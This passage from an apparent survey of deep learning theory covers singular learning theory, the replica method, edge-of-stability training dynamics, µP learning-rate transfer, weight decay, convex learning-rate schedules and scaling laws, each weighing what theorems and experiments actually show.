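Proofs of this kind usually fix the length of training and then let the model and dataset grow. Developers train larger models for longer, so the order of limits matters again. The proofs also assume random inputs, usually Gaussian, and mostly cover shallow models. Physicists have similar equations for deep networks that learn features, but the error is still uncontrolled when these equations are applied to a language model trained on real text.

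### A Bayesian theorem applied to gradient descent

The central results of singular learning theory are theorems, but people use them where their assumptions fail. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian learners, which start with a probability distribution over weights and update it on the data without running gradient descent.

In this theory, V(ε) is the share of all weight settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. An ordinary statistical model with d weights has λ = d/2. Neural networks usually have a smaller λ because many different weight settings compute the same function.

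Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, with both weights between 0 and 1, and the correct output is always zero. If the loss is (ab)², about 0.8% of all weight settings have a loss below one in a million. If the loss were a² + b², so that each weight mattered separately, the share would be about 10,000 times smaller. λ is 1/2 for the first loss and 1 for the second, so in the first case the two weights count as one parameter.

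Watanabe proved that, for a large number m of independent examples, the Bayesian learner's expected excess loss falls as λ/m. The learner also weighs different regions of weights by a score,

m × (loss) + λ ln m,

and favours the region with the lowest score. Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A but a coefficient 10 higher. The learner then favours A up to about 9,100 examples and B after that.

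Researchers now estimate λ around the weights that gradient descent finds, and track it during training. In small transformers it tends to change when the network's behaviour changes. Watanabe's formula does not show that the switch from A to B explains this, because it contains the number of examples and not the number of training steps. A network trained by gradient descent could move to B much earlier, or never reach it, depending on its path.

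The theorem also keeps the network fixed as the amount of data grows without limit. Large language models often have about 20 training tokens per weight, and the random dataset with four examples per dimension shows how misleading the limit of unlimited data can be when the ratio of examples to dimensions is fixed. Standard versions of the theorem require functions smoother than ReLU.

The learning coefficient may still be worth measuring. Researchers have tested estimates of it on deep linear networks, where the exact values are known. But for a network trained by gradient descent, they have to establish the coefficient's link to generalization by experiment, as with any effective theory.

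### Remembered successes

Physicists have applied the replica method to many infinite-range models. Parisi argues in *Two spaces looking for a geometer* that its results agree very well with simulations in all of them, and match the exact answers where these exist. Montanari and Sen (2022), in *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists*, add that such methods, properly used, give the correct answer with much less work than a proof requires.

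Such praise depends on how one counts failures. When the symmetric guess gave a negative entropy, physicists replaced the guess and kept the method. They were clearly right to do so, but if every failure is attributed to the guess, the method itself can hardly be said to fail. *One more discussion of the replica trick* (2010) similarly criticizes how the trick is used in practice. In principle, one should calculate E[Zᵏ] exactly, extend it to other values of k, and only then take the limits. In spin glasses, physicists do all of this at once, and the paper leaves open why it works.

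Anyone with a new problem needs to know how often the first plausible guess is right. It was right for the perceptron with real weights, about 5% off for the energy of the magnet, and more than 50% too high for the perceptron with weights of ±1. For random matrices, *Another Critique of the Replica Trick* discusses an eigenvalue statistic for which one version of the calculation recovers the known oscillations only after one adds solutions with broken symmetry. These cases rule out a success rate near 100%, but they are too few to estimate the rate.

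The proved cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Mathematicians could prove Gardner's formula for non-negative margins because the problem is convex, and convexity also makes replica symmetry more likely to hold. With negative margins the problem is not convex, physicists expect replica symmetry to break, and there is still no full proof. The examples used for teaching are an even narrower sample. Montanari and Sen explain non-rigorous techniques on examples where a rigorous argument gives the same conclusion. This is a sensible way to teach, and they do cover the failure of replica symmetry, but readers still see the full method mainly where it succeeds.

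Physicists found the largest errors without a proof, by noticing a negative entropy, counting the possible weights or running a simulation. Someone who uses an uncontrolled approximation for a trained network should therefore look for quantities with known limits and check those first. Such checks can reject a formula but not confirm it. Gardner and Derrida's value of 1.27 failed the counting test, but an incorrect value of 0.95 would have passed.

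A fair estimate of the method's reliability would need a list of predictions that physicists published before anyone could check them, including the ones that nobody later thought worth checking.

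## Gradient descent at the edge of stability

For gradient descent, the theorem came first, whereas for the magnet and the perceptron, physicists found the answers before they were proved. The theorem is correct, and people have long used it as a guide to choosing learning rates, but experiments published in 2021 showed that ordinary networks usually train under conditions it excludes.

### The classical guarantee

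A step of gradient descent changes the weights by −η∇L. If the loss were a perfectly straight slope, the step would lower it by η|∇L|², where |∇L| is the length of the gradient. Real loss surfaces bend upwards in some directions, so the step gains less. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss describes this bending. Its largest eigenvalue, the sharpness S, is the curvature in the direction where the surface bends upwards most. If the sharpness is at most S all along the step, the bending can take back at most half of S times the squared length of the step:

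L(after) ≤ L(before) − η|∇L|² + ½Sη²|∇L|² = L(before) − η(1 − ηS/2)|∇L|².

If S is below 2/η, the bracket is positive and every step lowers the loss until the gradient reaches zero. This result is called the descent lemma. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/S, where each step lowers the loss by at least |∇L|²/(2S). Since an ordinary training loss cannot fall below zero, the gradients must eventually become small. With this step size, their average squared length over T steps is at most 2S/T times the starting loss. The convergence theorems for very wide networks also guarantee that the final loss will be low, which the descent lemma does not.

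The threshold is exact when the loss is a parabola, Sx²/2. The gradient is then Sx, so each step replaces x with (1 − ηS)x. At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200.

| Curvature | Factor per step | Distance from the minimum after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | zero, after a single step |
| 190 | −0.9 | 0.5% of the starting distance |
| 200 | −1 | unchanged |
| 210 | −1.1 | 117 times the starting distance |

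At a curvature of 210, each step overshoots the minimum and lands 10% further away on the other side. The loss grows as the square of the distance, so after 50 steps it is nearly 14,000 times its starting value. A quadratic loss with many weights splits into separate parabolas, one for each eigenvector, and training diverges if the curvature of even one parabola is above the threshold.

### Training at the threshold

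*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) measured the sharpness of real networks throughout training. The experiments used full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training examples. Developers almost never train this way, but it removes the randomness of small batches and matches the setting of the lemma.

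One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR10. At a learning rate of 2/600, which puts the threshold at 600, the sharpness rose almost continually until the network reached 99% accuracy, but it stayed below the threshold. They call this rise progressive sharpening. At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 partway through training. The weights then began to swing along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, as on a parabola. About 215 steps later, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump.

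The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss fell over long periods while rising on many individual steps, whereas on a parabola it would have kept growing. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. They then trained at 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off and cut the learning rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped near the new threshold of 300. The learning rate had therefore been holding the sharpness at 200, which was not its natural maximum.

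They found the same pattern in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with various activation functions, each trained with two losses at a range of learning rates. It also appeared in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, in deep linear networks, and in three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR10. Gradient descent with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, has different thresholds on a parabola. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9, the threshold is 380 for one common version and about 136 for another. In their momentum experiments, the sharpness levelled off at the threshold for the version used.

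There are exceptions. The sharpness may rise only a little in shallow or very wide networks, or on easy data. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the sharpness often drops near the end of training. ReLU networks sometimes become unstable slightly below the threshold.

### A true theorem whose condition fails

The descent lemma is still true, but it requires the sharpness to stay below 2/η along the whole path, and this condition fails. A small enough learning rate can make the condition hold, but training then takes many more steps. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues followed the path that gradient descent takes with extremely small steps on a VGG, a standard image network. The sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. Staying below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 training steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, the same network trained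 in 329 steps, about a fiftieth as many.

The lemma does not cover the faster run, although the sharpness at the start suggests that it does. The classical recommendation of 1/S gives a learning rate of 0.16 for the initial sharpness of 6.3. The threshold at that learning rate is 12.5, and progressive sharpening soon pushes the sharpness up to it. Recomputing 1/S at every step would keep the guarantee. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tried this, it did clearly worse than keeping the learning rate fixed at its initial value, even though the fixed rate often raised the loss.

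It is also easy to read the lemma backwards. It guarantees progress below the threshold but does not predict failure above it. That prediction comes from the parabola, and it holds for a network only while the loss is close to quadratic. More general convergence proofs fail for the same networks if they conclude that the loss falls at every step. (Convex theory, which relies on assumptions that networks also violate, has nevertheless helped to predict good learning-rate schedules.)

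Still, the classical analysis identified the right value. In experiments, the sharpness settles near 2/η, and experimenters probably would not have compared it with that value if theorists had not already singled it out. The mistake was to treat sharpness as a fixed property of the problem, when in practice it adjusts to the learning rate.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained the adjustment by keeping one more term than the classical analysis does. Suppose the weights have swung a distance x from a point θ along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is

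∇L(θ + xu) = ∇L(θ) + Sxu + ½x²∇S + smaller terms.

The second term produces the swings and changes sign whenever the weights cross to the other side, so it largely cancels over two steps. The third term contains x², which is positive on both sides, so its effects add up. Since each step moves against the gradient, this term moves the weights in the direction that lowers the sharpness fastest. A quadratic approximation leaves it out because it comes from the third derivatives of the loss.

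A loss with two weights is enough to show what follows:

L(x, y) = ½(200 + y)x² − 2y.

This is a valley. Its floor slopes down as y increases, and its walls get steeper in the same direction. The sharpness is very nearly 200 + y. At a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent gives exactly

x → −(1 + 0.01y) x,

y → y + 0.01 (2 − x²/2).

If gradient descent starts at a sharpness of 200 and a small displacement of x = 0.02, y at first rises by 0.02 per step, which is progressive sharpening. Since y is positive, x grows a little with every swing. After a little over 200 steps, the sharpness is about 204 and x has reached 2, and from then on the x² term outweighs the slope of the floor. The swings keep growing, to about 7, and within about 90 more steps they drive the sharpness down to about 196. Below 200 the swings shrink, the sharpness starts to climb again, and the cycle repeats.

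Damian and colleagues derive equations of the same form for general losses. The 2 becomes α, the rate at which the ordinary gradient pushes the sharpness up, and x² is multiplied by β, the squared length of ∇S. A change of variables turns them into the predator–prey equations of ecology, with the swings as predators and the sharpness as prey. The gradient's upward push on the sharpness balances the downward push from the swings when the swings have size √(2α/β), which is 2 in the example. In their experiments with real networks, the cycles died down towards this balance.

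In the example, gradient descent makes no lasting progress because it can lower the loss only by moving along y, which also raises the sharpness. In a real network, it can move in many other directions. Damian and colleagues show that gradient descent stays close to a constrained path where the sharpness is at or below 2/η. By a version of the descent lemma, the loss falls steadily along this path. The classical argument, applied to the constrained path instead of the oscillating one, therefore still explains why training makes progress.

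They also proved a bound on the distance between the two paths, assuming progressive sharpening, only one direction at the threshold, and several limits on the higher derivatives of the loss. The error shrinks with ε = η√α, so this is a controlled approximation in the sense of the previous section. But the theorem covers only a number of steps of order 1/ε. In the two-weight example, 1/ε is about 70, while a full cycle takes around 500 steps. The constant in front of 1/ε is unspecified, so 70 is only a rough guide, but the proof clearly does not extend to a whole training run.

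The predictions held for much longer than that in experiments with a small MLP, a small convolutional network and a two-layer transformer. Damian and colleagues also checked most of their assumptions numerically. The assumed limit on the fourth derivative failed in some runs, especially with the logistic loss, and those runs required more elaborate equations.

### Averaging out the swings

In most networks, several directions reach the threshold one after another, and the swings along them affect each other, often chaotically. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) calculates only the smoothed path through the middle of the swings, rather than the swings themselves.

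With one unstable direction, the average of x is zero, so the swinging term drops out of the average gradient. The x² term remains. If σ² is the average of x², the smoothed weights follow

dθ/dt = −η (∇L + ½σ²∇S).

This is gradient descent with tiny steps on the loss plus a penalty on sharpness. To find σ², they use the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. Only one value holds it exactly there:

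σ² = 2α/β.

The resulting path is called a central flow. In the two-weight example, σ² is 4 whatever the shape of the cycle. Over a full cycle y returns to its starting value, so the average of 2 − x²/2 must be zero and the average of x² must be 4. The flow also predicts that the smoothed loss exceeds the loss on the central path by σ²/η, or 400 in the example, because the swinging weights are on the walls of the valley rather than on its floor.

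When several directions are unstable, a covariance matrix replaces the single number σ². The sharpness limit again determines this matrix uniquely, and a computer can find it by solving an optimization problem. The method tracks only a mean and a covariance, as the simplest version of cumulant propagation does.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested the central flow on six architectures, including a residual network, a transformer and Mamba, a newer sequence model. They ran each optimizer and its central flow from the same starting weights. The two usually stayed close for the whole run, whereas the flow without the sharpness penalty drifted away once training reached the edge. In a vision transformer with a learning rate of 0.01, the first direction reached the threshold around step 2,900 and the second around step 3,600, and the central flow followed both events. When three directions were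 unstable, it also predicted the average size of the swings in each, although the swings looked erratic.

The match between the flow and real training gets worse as the learning rate grows, and at very high rates real training can suddenly diverge, which the flow never does. The match is also worse for networks with ReLU or other activation functions with corners, after very large spikes, and often with cross-entropy loss. Simulating the flow takes so much computation that the tests used small networks on part of CIFAR10 and an artificial sorting task.

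Cohen, Damian and colleagues call their analysis "currently nonrigorous" and rely on experiments to support it. Their derivation assumes that the swings are fast compared with everything else and that the sharpness levels off, which is observed rather than derived. Although the approximation is uncontrolled, they can prove that the loss never rises along the flow itself and falls no faster than it would without the sharpness penalty. A higher learning rate therefore moves the weights faster but also confines them to a region of lower sharpness.

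### Optimizers that adjust their own steps

Most developers use adaptive optimizers, which adjust the size of their steps during training. Cohen, Damian and colleagues derive central flows for two of them, RMSProp and a simplified version called Scalar RMSProp. RMSProp divides each weight's learning rate by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradient. Scalar RMSProp uses one average for all the weights. The popular optimizer Adam is essentially RMSProp with momentum.

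In Scalar RMSProp, oscillation restores stability in two ways. It lowers the sharpness, as in ordinary gradient descent, and it makes the gradients larger, which shrinks the steps. At the edge of stability, the effective learning rate (the chosen rate after division) averages 2/S, the largest stable value at sharpness S. This average doesn't depend on the chosen rate, which, according to the central flow, only sets the strength of the sharpness penalty there.

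A higher setting can thus slow training at first and speed it up later, because the weights move into flatter regions where larger steps are stable. To test this explanation, the researchers removed the sharpness penalty from the flow but kept the rule for step sizes. The loss fell faster at first but more slowly in the long run. The result was similar for RMSProp. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to a loss curve, because changing one part of the proposed mechanism had the effect that the explanation predicts.

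### Small batches

Neither the theorem of Damian and colleagues nor the central flows cover training on random batches of examples, which is how developers normally train. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that with small batches the sharpness does not always settle, and that the learning rate alone does not determine its level. Higher learning rates and smaller batches both lead to lower sharpness.

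A parabola shows why batch size should matter. Suppose every batch has its minimum at x = 0 but its own curvature, with mean S and variance v. The average of x² then changes at each step by the factor

(1 − ηS)² + η²v.

With learning rate η, mean curvature S and variance v in the curvature between batches, the mean squared swing shrinks only if S + v/S is below 2/η. With η = 0.01 and S = 150, full-batch training would be stable. With smaller batches, each step multiplies the mean squared swing by 0.25 + v/10,000, so the swings grow if v is above 7,500. If the curvature of single examples has a variance of 750,000, a batch of 200 gives v = 3,750 and training is stable, but a batch of 50 gives v = 15,000 and the swings grow.

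*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) describes a stochastic edge of stability of this kind, where a smaller batch can make the optimizer diverge on the local quadratic approximation. For Adam with large batches, the corresponding test is whether a slightly higher learning rate would cause divergence if the current step-size adjustments were held fixed. The paper applies both tests to language model training, which is much closer to practice than full-batch training on 5,000 images.

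Other recent work extends the idea to more optimizers. *The Road Taken* (2026) cites a 2026 conference paper on how momentum further constrains sharpness at the stochastic edge, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites one on variants of gradient descent that measure step length differently. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) studies Adam and lists provable oscillation among its topics.

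Central flows may be harder to extend to small batches than to momentum. Cohen, Damian and colleagues point out that training with small, random batches may not oscillate around a single smooth path. A flow might still predict the loss curve even if it could not predict the weights.

### What theorists have proved

Several theorems describe training at the edge of stability, but mostly for losses chosen because they are easy to analyse. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function and proved why gradient descent on it, from a large region of starting points, ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. Others have proved convergence despite instability for certain two-dimensional problems and for a network with one neuron. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*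 (2026) analyses the threshold using the mathematics of how a steady state gives way to oscillation.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every step lowers the loss if sharpness stays below 2/η | Proved, but the condition usually fails at practical learning rates |
| Sharpness rises until it reaches 2/η | Rise proved for deep linear networks and a two-layer network; measured in many others |
| Oscillation brings sharpness back down | Derived for general losses; proved for one unstable direction over a limited number of steps |
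| Central flows predict the smoothed path | Derived informally; measured on small networks with full batches |
| Smaller batches lead to lower sharpness | Measured; derived for simple models |

The informal derivation covers more than the proofs do, since it handles any number of unstable directions and two adaptive optimizers. A proof would still be useful because it could show in advance which learning rates and architectures make the flow unreliable. At present, researchers have to find this out by running the optimizer and the flow side by side, which is practical only for small networks.

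Before training reaches the edge of stability, gradient descent with ordinary step sizes often stays very close to the path it would take with infinitely small steps. Even this lacks a satisfactory proof. The known bounds on the distance between the two paths grow exponentially with time, so they are far too pessimistic.

The largest gap is progressive sharpening. Simon and colleagues report that theorists have proved it for deep linear networks but have no quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear ones. Damian and colleagues assume it at the start of their argument. The central flow reproduces it but doesn't explain it, because the flow takes the loss surface as given and doesn't use the fact that the loss comes from a neural network. So theorists can now explain what happens at the edge of stability, but nobody can yet calculate from an untrained network and its dataset how soon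 training will reach it.

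## Which predictions practitioners have used

All developers have to choose a learning rate, but few need to know when training will reach the edge of stability. A practical test of theory is therefore whether theorists made a prediction about a choice like the learning rate before the experiment, and whether anyone then used it. The prediction has to come first because a flexible theory can usually explain a recipe that already works. Critical initialization fails this test because engineers were using it before theorists explained it. The best-known prediction that passes is maximal update parameterization (µP).

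### Scaling the learning rate with width

Training a large model several times to compare learning rates costs too much, so developers would like to find the best rate on a small model and reuse it. With standard settings, the small model's best rate often doesn't work well for the large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained MLPs on CIFAR10 and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192.

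Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived µP in 2021 by asking how to scale the settings so that every layer of an infinitely wide network still learns features. A neuron in a hidden layer of width n receives n signals of size about 1, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. The usual random starting weights have size about 1/√n, so the sum has size about 1.

Training changes the weights in a coordinated way. The optimizer Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, however large or small the gradient is. For a given example, these changes mostly push the sum in the same direction, so one step moves it by about

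η × n.

With a learning rate of 0.001, the sum moves by about 0.26 at a width of 256 and by about 8 at a width of 8,192, which is far larger than a signal of size 1. To keep the movement at 0.26, the developer must divide the learning rate by 8,192/256 = 32, which gives about 0.00003. As the network widened, the movement would shrink to zero and the layer would stop learning features if the rate fell faster than 1/n, while the signals would grow without bound if it fell more slowly. The rate must therefore scale as 1/n for the layer to learn features at infinite width.

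Biases and first-layer weights keep the same learning rate as the network gets wider. A bias is a single number, and a first-layer weight belongs to a sum over the inputs, and the number of inputs does not grow with the width. Dividing every learning rate by 32 would therefore slow the first layer needlessly, and no single learning rate suits all the layers of a very wide network.

| Weights | Starting variance | Adam learning rate | Change in the rate from width 256 to 8,192 |
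|---|---|---|---|
| First layer and biases | same at every width | same at every width | none |
| Hidden layers | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n | 32 times smaller |
| Output layer | proportional to 1/n² | proportional to 1/n | 32 times smaller |

The small starting weights in the output layer put the network in the rich limit. With plain gradient descent, the hidden layers keep the same learning rate at every width, because their gradients already shrink as the network widens. Transformers also need a change to attention, which compares two lists of d numbers by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. Engineers normally divide this sum by √d, which is right for unrelated lists, but training makes the lists related, so µP divides by d instead.

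### The 2022 experiments and what followed

When Yang and colleagues applied these rules to the MLPs, the best learning rate stayed nearly the same at all widths. They then tested 256 combinations of settings on a 13-million-weight version of the language model BERT, which took about as much compute as training the 350-million-weight BERT-large once. The settings they copied to BERT-large gave a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published recipe. When they copied settings without µP, training diverged.

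The largest test of µP in "Tensor Programs V" used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. The researchers tuned the settings on a model 168 times smaller and copied them to the large one. Tuning took 7% of the computation needed to train the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, while a re-run with the original GPT-3 settings reached 2.03. The experiment showed that copied settings can work well at this size. However, the re-run used a different form of attention by mistake, and the µP model used higher-precision arithmetic to avoid numerical problems, so the difference of 0.05 may not be due to µP.

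*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several language models with published recipes that used variants of µP. The evidence that commercial models used it is less direct. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, Grok-2's configuration files suggest that it used µP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites a µP paper that OpenAI staff co-wrote.

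Extending the rules to depth took longer. To get a finite limit for deep transformers, theorists multiply each block's output by L^(−α), where L is the number of layers. In 2023, Yang and co-authors used a heuristic about the diversity of features to argue that α = 0.5 works best in practice and that no value would allow settings to transfer across depth. In *Don't be lazy* (2025), Dey, Zhang and colleagues found that transfer does work with α = 1 and matching changes to other settings, a recipe they call CompleteP. Going from 2 layers to 128 makes each block's contribution 64 times smaller with α = 1, but only 8 times smaller with α = 0.5.

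The best learning rate stayed stable over this whole range with α = 1, but with none of the alternatives Dey and colleagues tried. For models with 1.9 billion weights, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than µP to reach the same loss at the best shape, and 34.4% less with 179 layers. Dey and colleagues also favour α = 1 on theoretical grounds, because it is the only value at which every layer keeps learning in a nonlinear way as depth grows. Smaller values leave the layers partly lazy. Theorists had two candidate limits and needed an experiment to choose between them.

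### Why transfer works

µP comes from Tensor Programs, a largely rigorous body of work that describes infinitely wide networks exactly. But its theorems give no bound on the error at the widths people use. Simon and colleagues also note that real networks are far narrower than their datasets are large, which is the opposite of what the infinite-width limit assumes.

Transfer is useful only if the small model is wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, while its loss would still improve with width. Even a perfect description of the infinite-width limit would not explain why both conditions hold, which Yang and colleagues called a theoretical puzzle. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) approaches the puzzle by comparing convergence rates. Suppose the best achievable loss at width n exceeds its infinite-width value by an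 amount proportional to 1/n. Near the optimum, the extra loss from a slightly wrong learning rate grows as the square of the error. If the best learning rate converges only as 1/√n, copying it from the small model adds about 1/n to the loss, and tuning on a small model has no lasting advantage over tuning the large model directly. If it converges as 1/n, copying adds only about 1/n², and transfer saves computation.

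Under the assumptions of Ghosh and colleagues, theory guarantees only the slower rate. They also built an artificial task where a small ReLU network follows µP and the best learning rate still jumps at a width of 8,192. Anyone who had tuned on narrower networks would have picked a clearly worse learning rate. To explain why this does not usually happen in practice, they split the progress of training into a few dominant directions and a remainder. In Llama-style transformers, the dominant part was nearly the same at every width, while the remainder improved as the models got wider. They conjecture that the dominant part determines the best learning rate and the remainder makes wider models better.

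Proofs exist only for much simpler networks. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proves that the best learning rate converges to a positive constant as the width n grows in deep linear networks trained by gradient descent. After one step, the remaining error is of order 1/√n, so going from width 256 to 8,192 would reduce it by a factor of about 5.7. The approximation is controlled, but these networks can compute only linear functions. An earlier explanation was that transfer works because the sharpness is similar at all widths under μP. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) finds that this is not enough, even in a solvable model. A leading eigenvalue that agrees across widths determines the learning rate at which training becomes unstable, but the best learning rate for a long run can be different.

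### The role of weight decay

Kosson and colleagues challenged the usual explanation more directly. They trained LLaMA models with up to a billion weights and checked the assumption behind the ηn calculation, which is that a step pushes all the terms of a neuron's sum in the same direction. The assumption held only briefly at the start of training.

The reason is batch size, since each step combines the gradients of about a million tokens. A token's own gradient matches its signals perfectly, so that contribution adds up as the calculation assumes. An unrelated token's gradient matches them only by chance, and at width n its effect is about √n times smaller. But there are about a million such tokens, and their random contributions add up to about √(1,048,576/n) times the token's own, or 23 times at a width of 2,048. µP's assumption holds early in training, when the gradients of different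 tokens mostly agree. They disagree later, and the movement then depends on width in a different way.

From then on, according to Kosson and colleagues, weight decay does the work. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The weights eventually reach a size where this shrinkage balances the growth from training, and the relative change per step is then proportional to

√(ηλ),

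where λ is the strength of the decay. Their measurements showed that late in training this relative change should be the same at every width. µP's own rule would make it four times smaller in a network 16 times wider. Developers had already found by experiment that µP transfers well only if they raise λ by the same factor by which they lower η. This keeps the product ηλ constant and so eventually cancels µP's reduction in the relative change.

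On this account, µP's remaining effect is to make the first steps of wide networks smaller, which is a kind of warm-up. Kosson and colleagues tested this by replacing µP's scaling with other warm-up schedules. The learning rate did not transfer well with the usual linear warm-up, even when it lasted for half of training. It did transfer with an exponential warm-up, though that schedule needed some tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites several studies in which transfer worked mainly early in training unless developers adjusted the weight decay.

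µP is a successful prediction, but its explanation is incomplete. The derivation gave developers the right rule for the first part of training, and they found the correction for the rest of training by trial and error. In 2022 Yang and colleagues listed weight decay among the settings that do not transfer. A developer who followed their rules and left the weight decay coefficient λ fixed would choose a poor learning rate for a long run.

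### Learning-rate schedules and convex theory

Developers also change the learning rate during a run, usually lowering it towards zero at the end. Here the useful theory comes from convex optimization, the study of bowl-shaped losses without separate valleys. Suppose that gradient descent starts at a distance D from the minimum and the gradient is never longer than G. After T steps with learning rate η, the average loss along the way exceeds the minimum by at most

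D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

The first term is the error from not having travelled far enough, and the second is the error from jumping around the minimum. A higher learning rate reduces the first and increases the second. The best compromise is η = D/(G√T), so a run four times as long should use half the learning rate.

The loss |x| shows why lowering the learning rate at the end of training helps. Its slope has size 1 everywhere except at the minimum, so a learning rate of 0.1 always gives a step of 0.1. Gradient descent might therefore jump between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. A high rate helps the weights approach the minimum quickly, but only smaller steps can then bring them closer.

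*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp et al., 2025) reports that bounds from convex theory closely match how learning-rate schedules behave in large-model training, even though the loss of a neural network is not convex.

Nobody knows D or G for a language model, so only the shape of the formula applies to one. A developer who uses the bound to choose a schedule is treating it as an effective theory, and the reason to trust it is its agreement with experiments.

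The agreement may arise because the proof of the bound above needs a condition weaker than convexity, and only at the points training visits. At each of these points, the loss must slope downhill towards the final solution at least as steeply, on average, as a straight line from the current loss to the final loss. A loss with many valleys could satisfy this along one path, and experimenters could check whether it does. Alternatively, people may remember this theorem because it happened to fit. Recomputing the classical learning rate of 1/S at every step also has a theorem behind it but works badly on real networks, and we can't tell from the two theorems alone which one will carry over to networks.

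### Batch sizes and optimizers

For plain stochastic gradient descent, the practice of doubling the learning rate when the batch size doubles began as a rule of thumb. Theorists later derived it by modeling training as a continuous process with noise from the random choice of batches. The same approach gave a different rule for adaptive optimizers such as Adam. Their learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large calls for twice the learning rate instead of four times.

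Neither rule determines the batch size, which depends on what the developer wants to save. Training takes the fewest steps with very large batches and the least computation with very small ones. McCandlish and colleagues proposed a simple model of this trade-off in 2018, in which a run at the "critical" batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. The model is a typical effective theory because it uses two measured quantities and is not meant to describe the network in detail.

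Theory has also influenced the design of optimizers. Simon and colleagues list Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, as one of several theoretically motivated optimizers. But they say it is still unclear why Adam and Muon train language models better than plain gradient descent. Kosson and colleagues suggest that Muon may avoid the changes in alignment that undermine µP's assumptions. Ghosh and colleagues found that Muon's progress is spread over many more directions than Adam's, so their explanation of transfer may not apply to Muon.

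### Scaling laws

The formulas that have probably most influenced the training of language models were found by experiment rather than derived. They describe how a model's test loss falls as a power of the number of weights, the amount of data and the computation used. Developers fit these formulas to results from small models and use them to decide how large a model to train and on how much data. The figure of about 20 training tokens per weight comes from such fits.

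Theorists would like to calculate the exponents. Even a small error matters. If the part of the loss that more data can remove falls as the amount of data to the power −0.1, halving that part takes 1,024 times as much data, compared with 32 times as much if the exponent is −0.2. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) says a popular explanation is that the power laws in the loss come from power laws already in the data, such as Zipf's law for the frequency of words. This makes a power law plausible but does not give its exponent. Simon and colleagues say that no framework can yet predict the exponents reliably across realistic settings.

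The most promising attempt so far is by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They use two properties of a text that are measurable without training a model. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. The other is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the preceding context gets longer.

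A rough argument shows how two such properties could fix an exponent. Suppose the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β). In a dataset of D tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D, so a model can detect only real ones larger than that, which reach back about D^(1/(2β)) places. If the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls as n^(−γ), the loss that more data could remove then falls as

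D^(−γ/(2β)).

With β = 1 and γ = 0.4, the exponent is −0.2. A hundred times more data would let the model use text ten times further back and reduce this part of the loss by a factor of 2.5.

Cagnetta and colleagues report that their formula closely matches the exponents they measured for GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on two datasets, TinyStories and WikiText. The formula has no parameters they could have adjusted to fit the results, so this is nearly as good as a prediction made in advance. However, the theory covers only the case where data is the limiting factor, and it does not predict how the loss depends on the number of weights. Two datasets are also too few to show that it works for the mixtures of web text, code and books that developers use. A developer who can do a few small training runs can measure the exponent directly. The theory would become useful in practice if it could predict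 how the exponent changes with the choice of data before anyone trains a model.

### Measures of generalization

Theorists have proposed many measures meant to indicate how well a trained network will generalize, usually testing them on only a few networks. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 such measures, some from theoretical bounds and some from experiments, on over 10,000 convolutional networks.

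Jiang and colleagues trained networks with systematically varied settings. This was necessary because a measure meant to predict generalization can correlate with test error only because both depend on the same setting. For example, if wider networks generalize better and also have larger weights, the size of the weights will appear to predict generalization. An experimenter can check for this by comparing networks of the same width. Jiang and colleagues found that some measures failed surprisingly and others looked promising.

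A valid PAC-Bayes bound can hold for all 10,000 networks and still rank them in the wrong order, so its ranking has to be tested separately. Developers with held-out data have had little reason to use any of these measures. ARC's heuristic arguments have been used even less in practice.

### The dispute over alchemy

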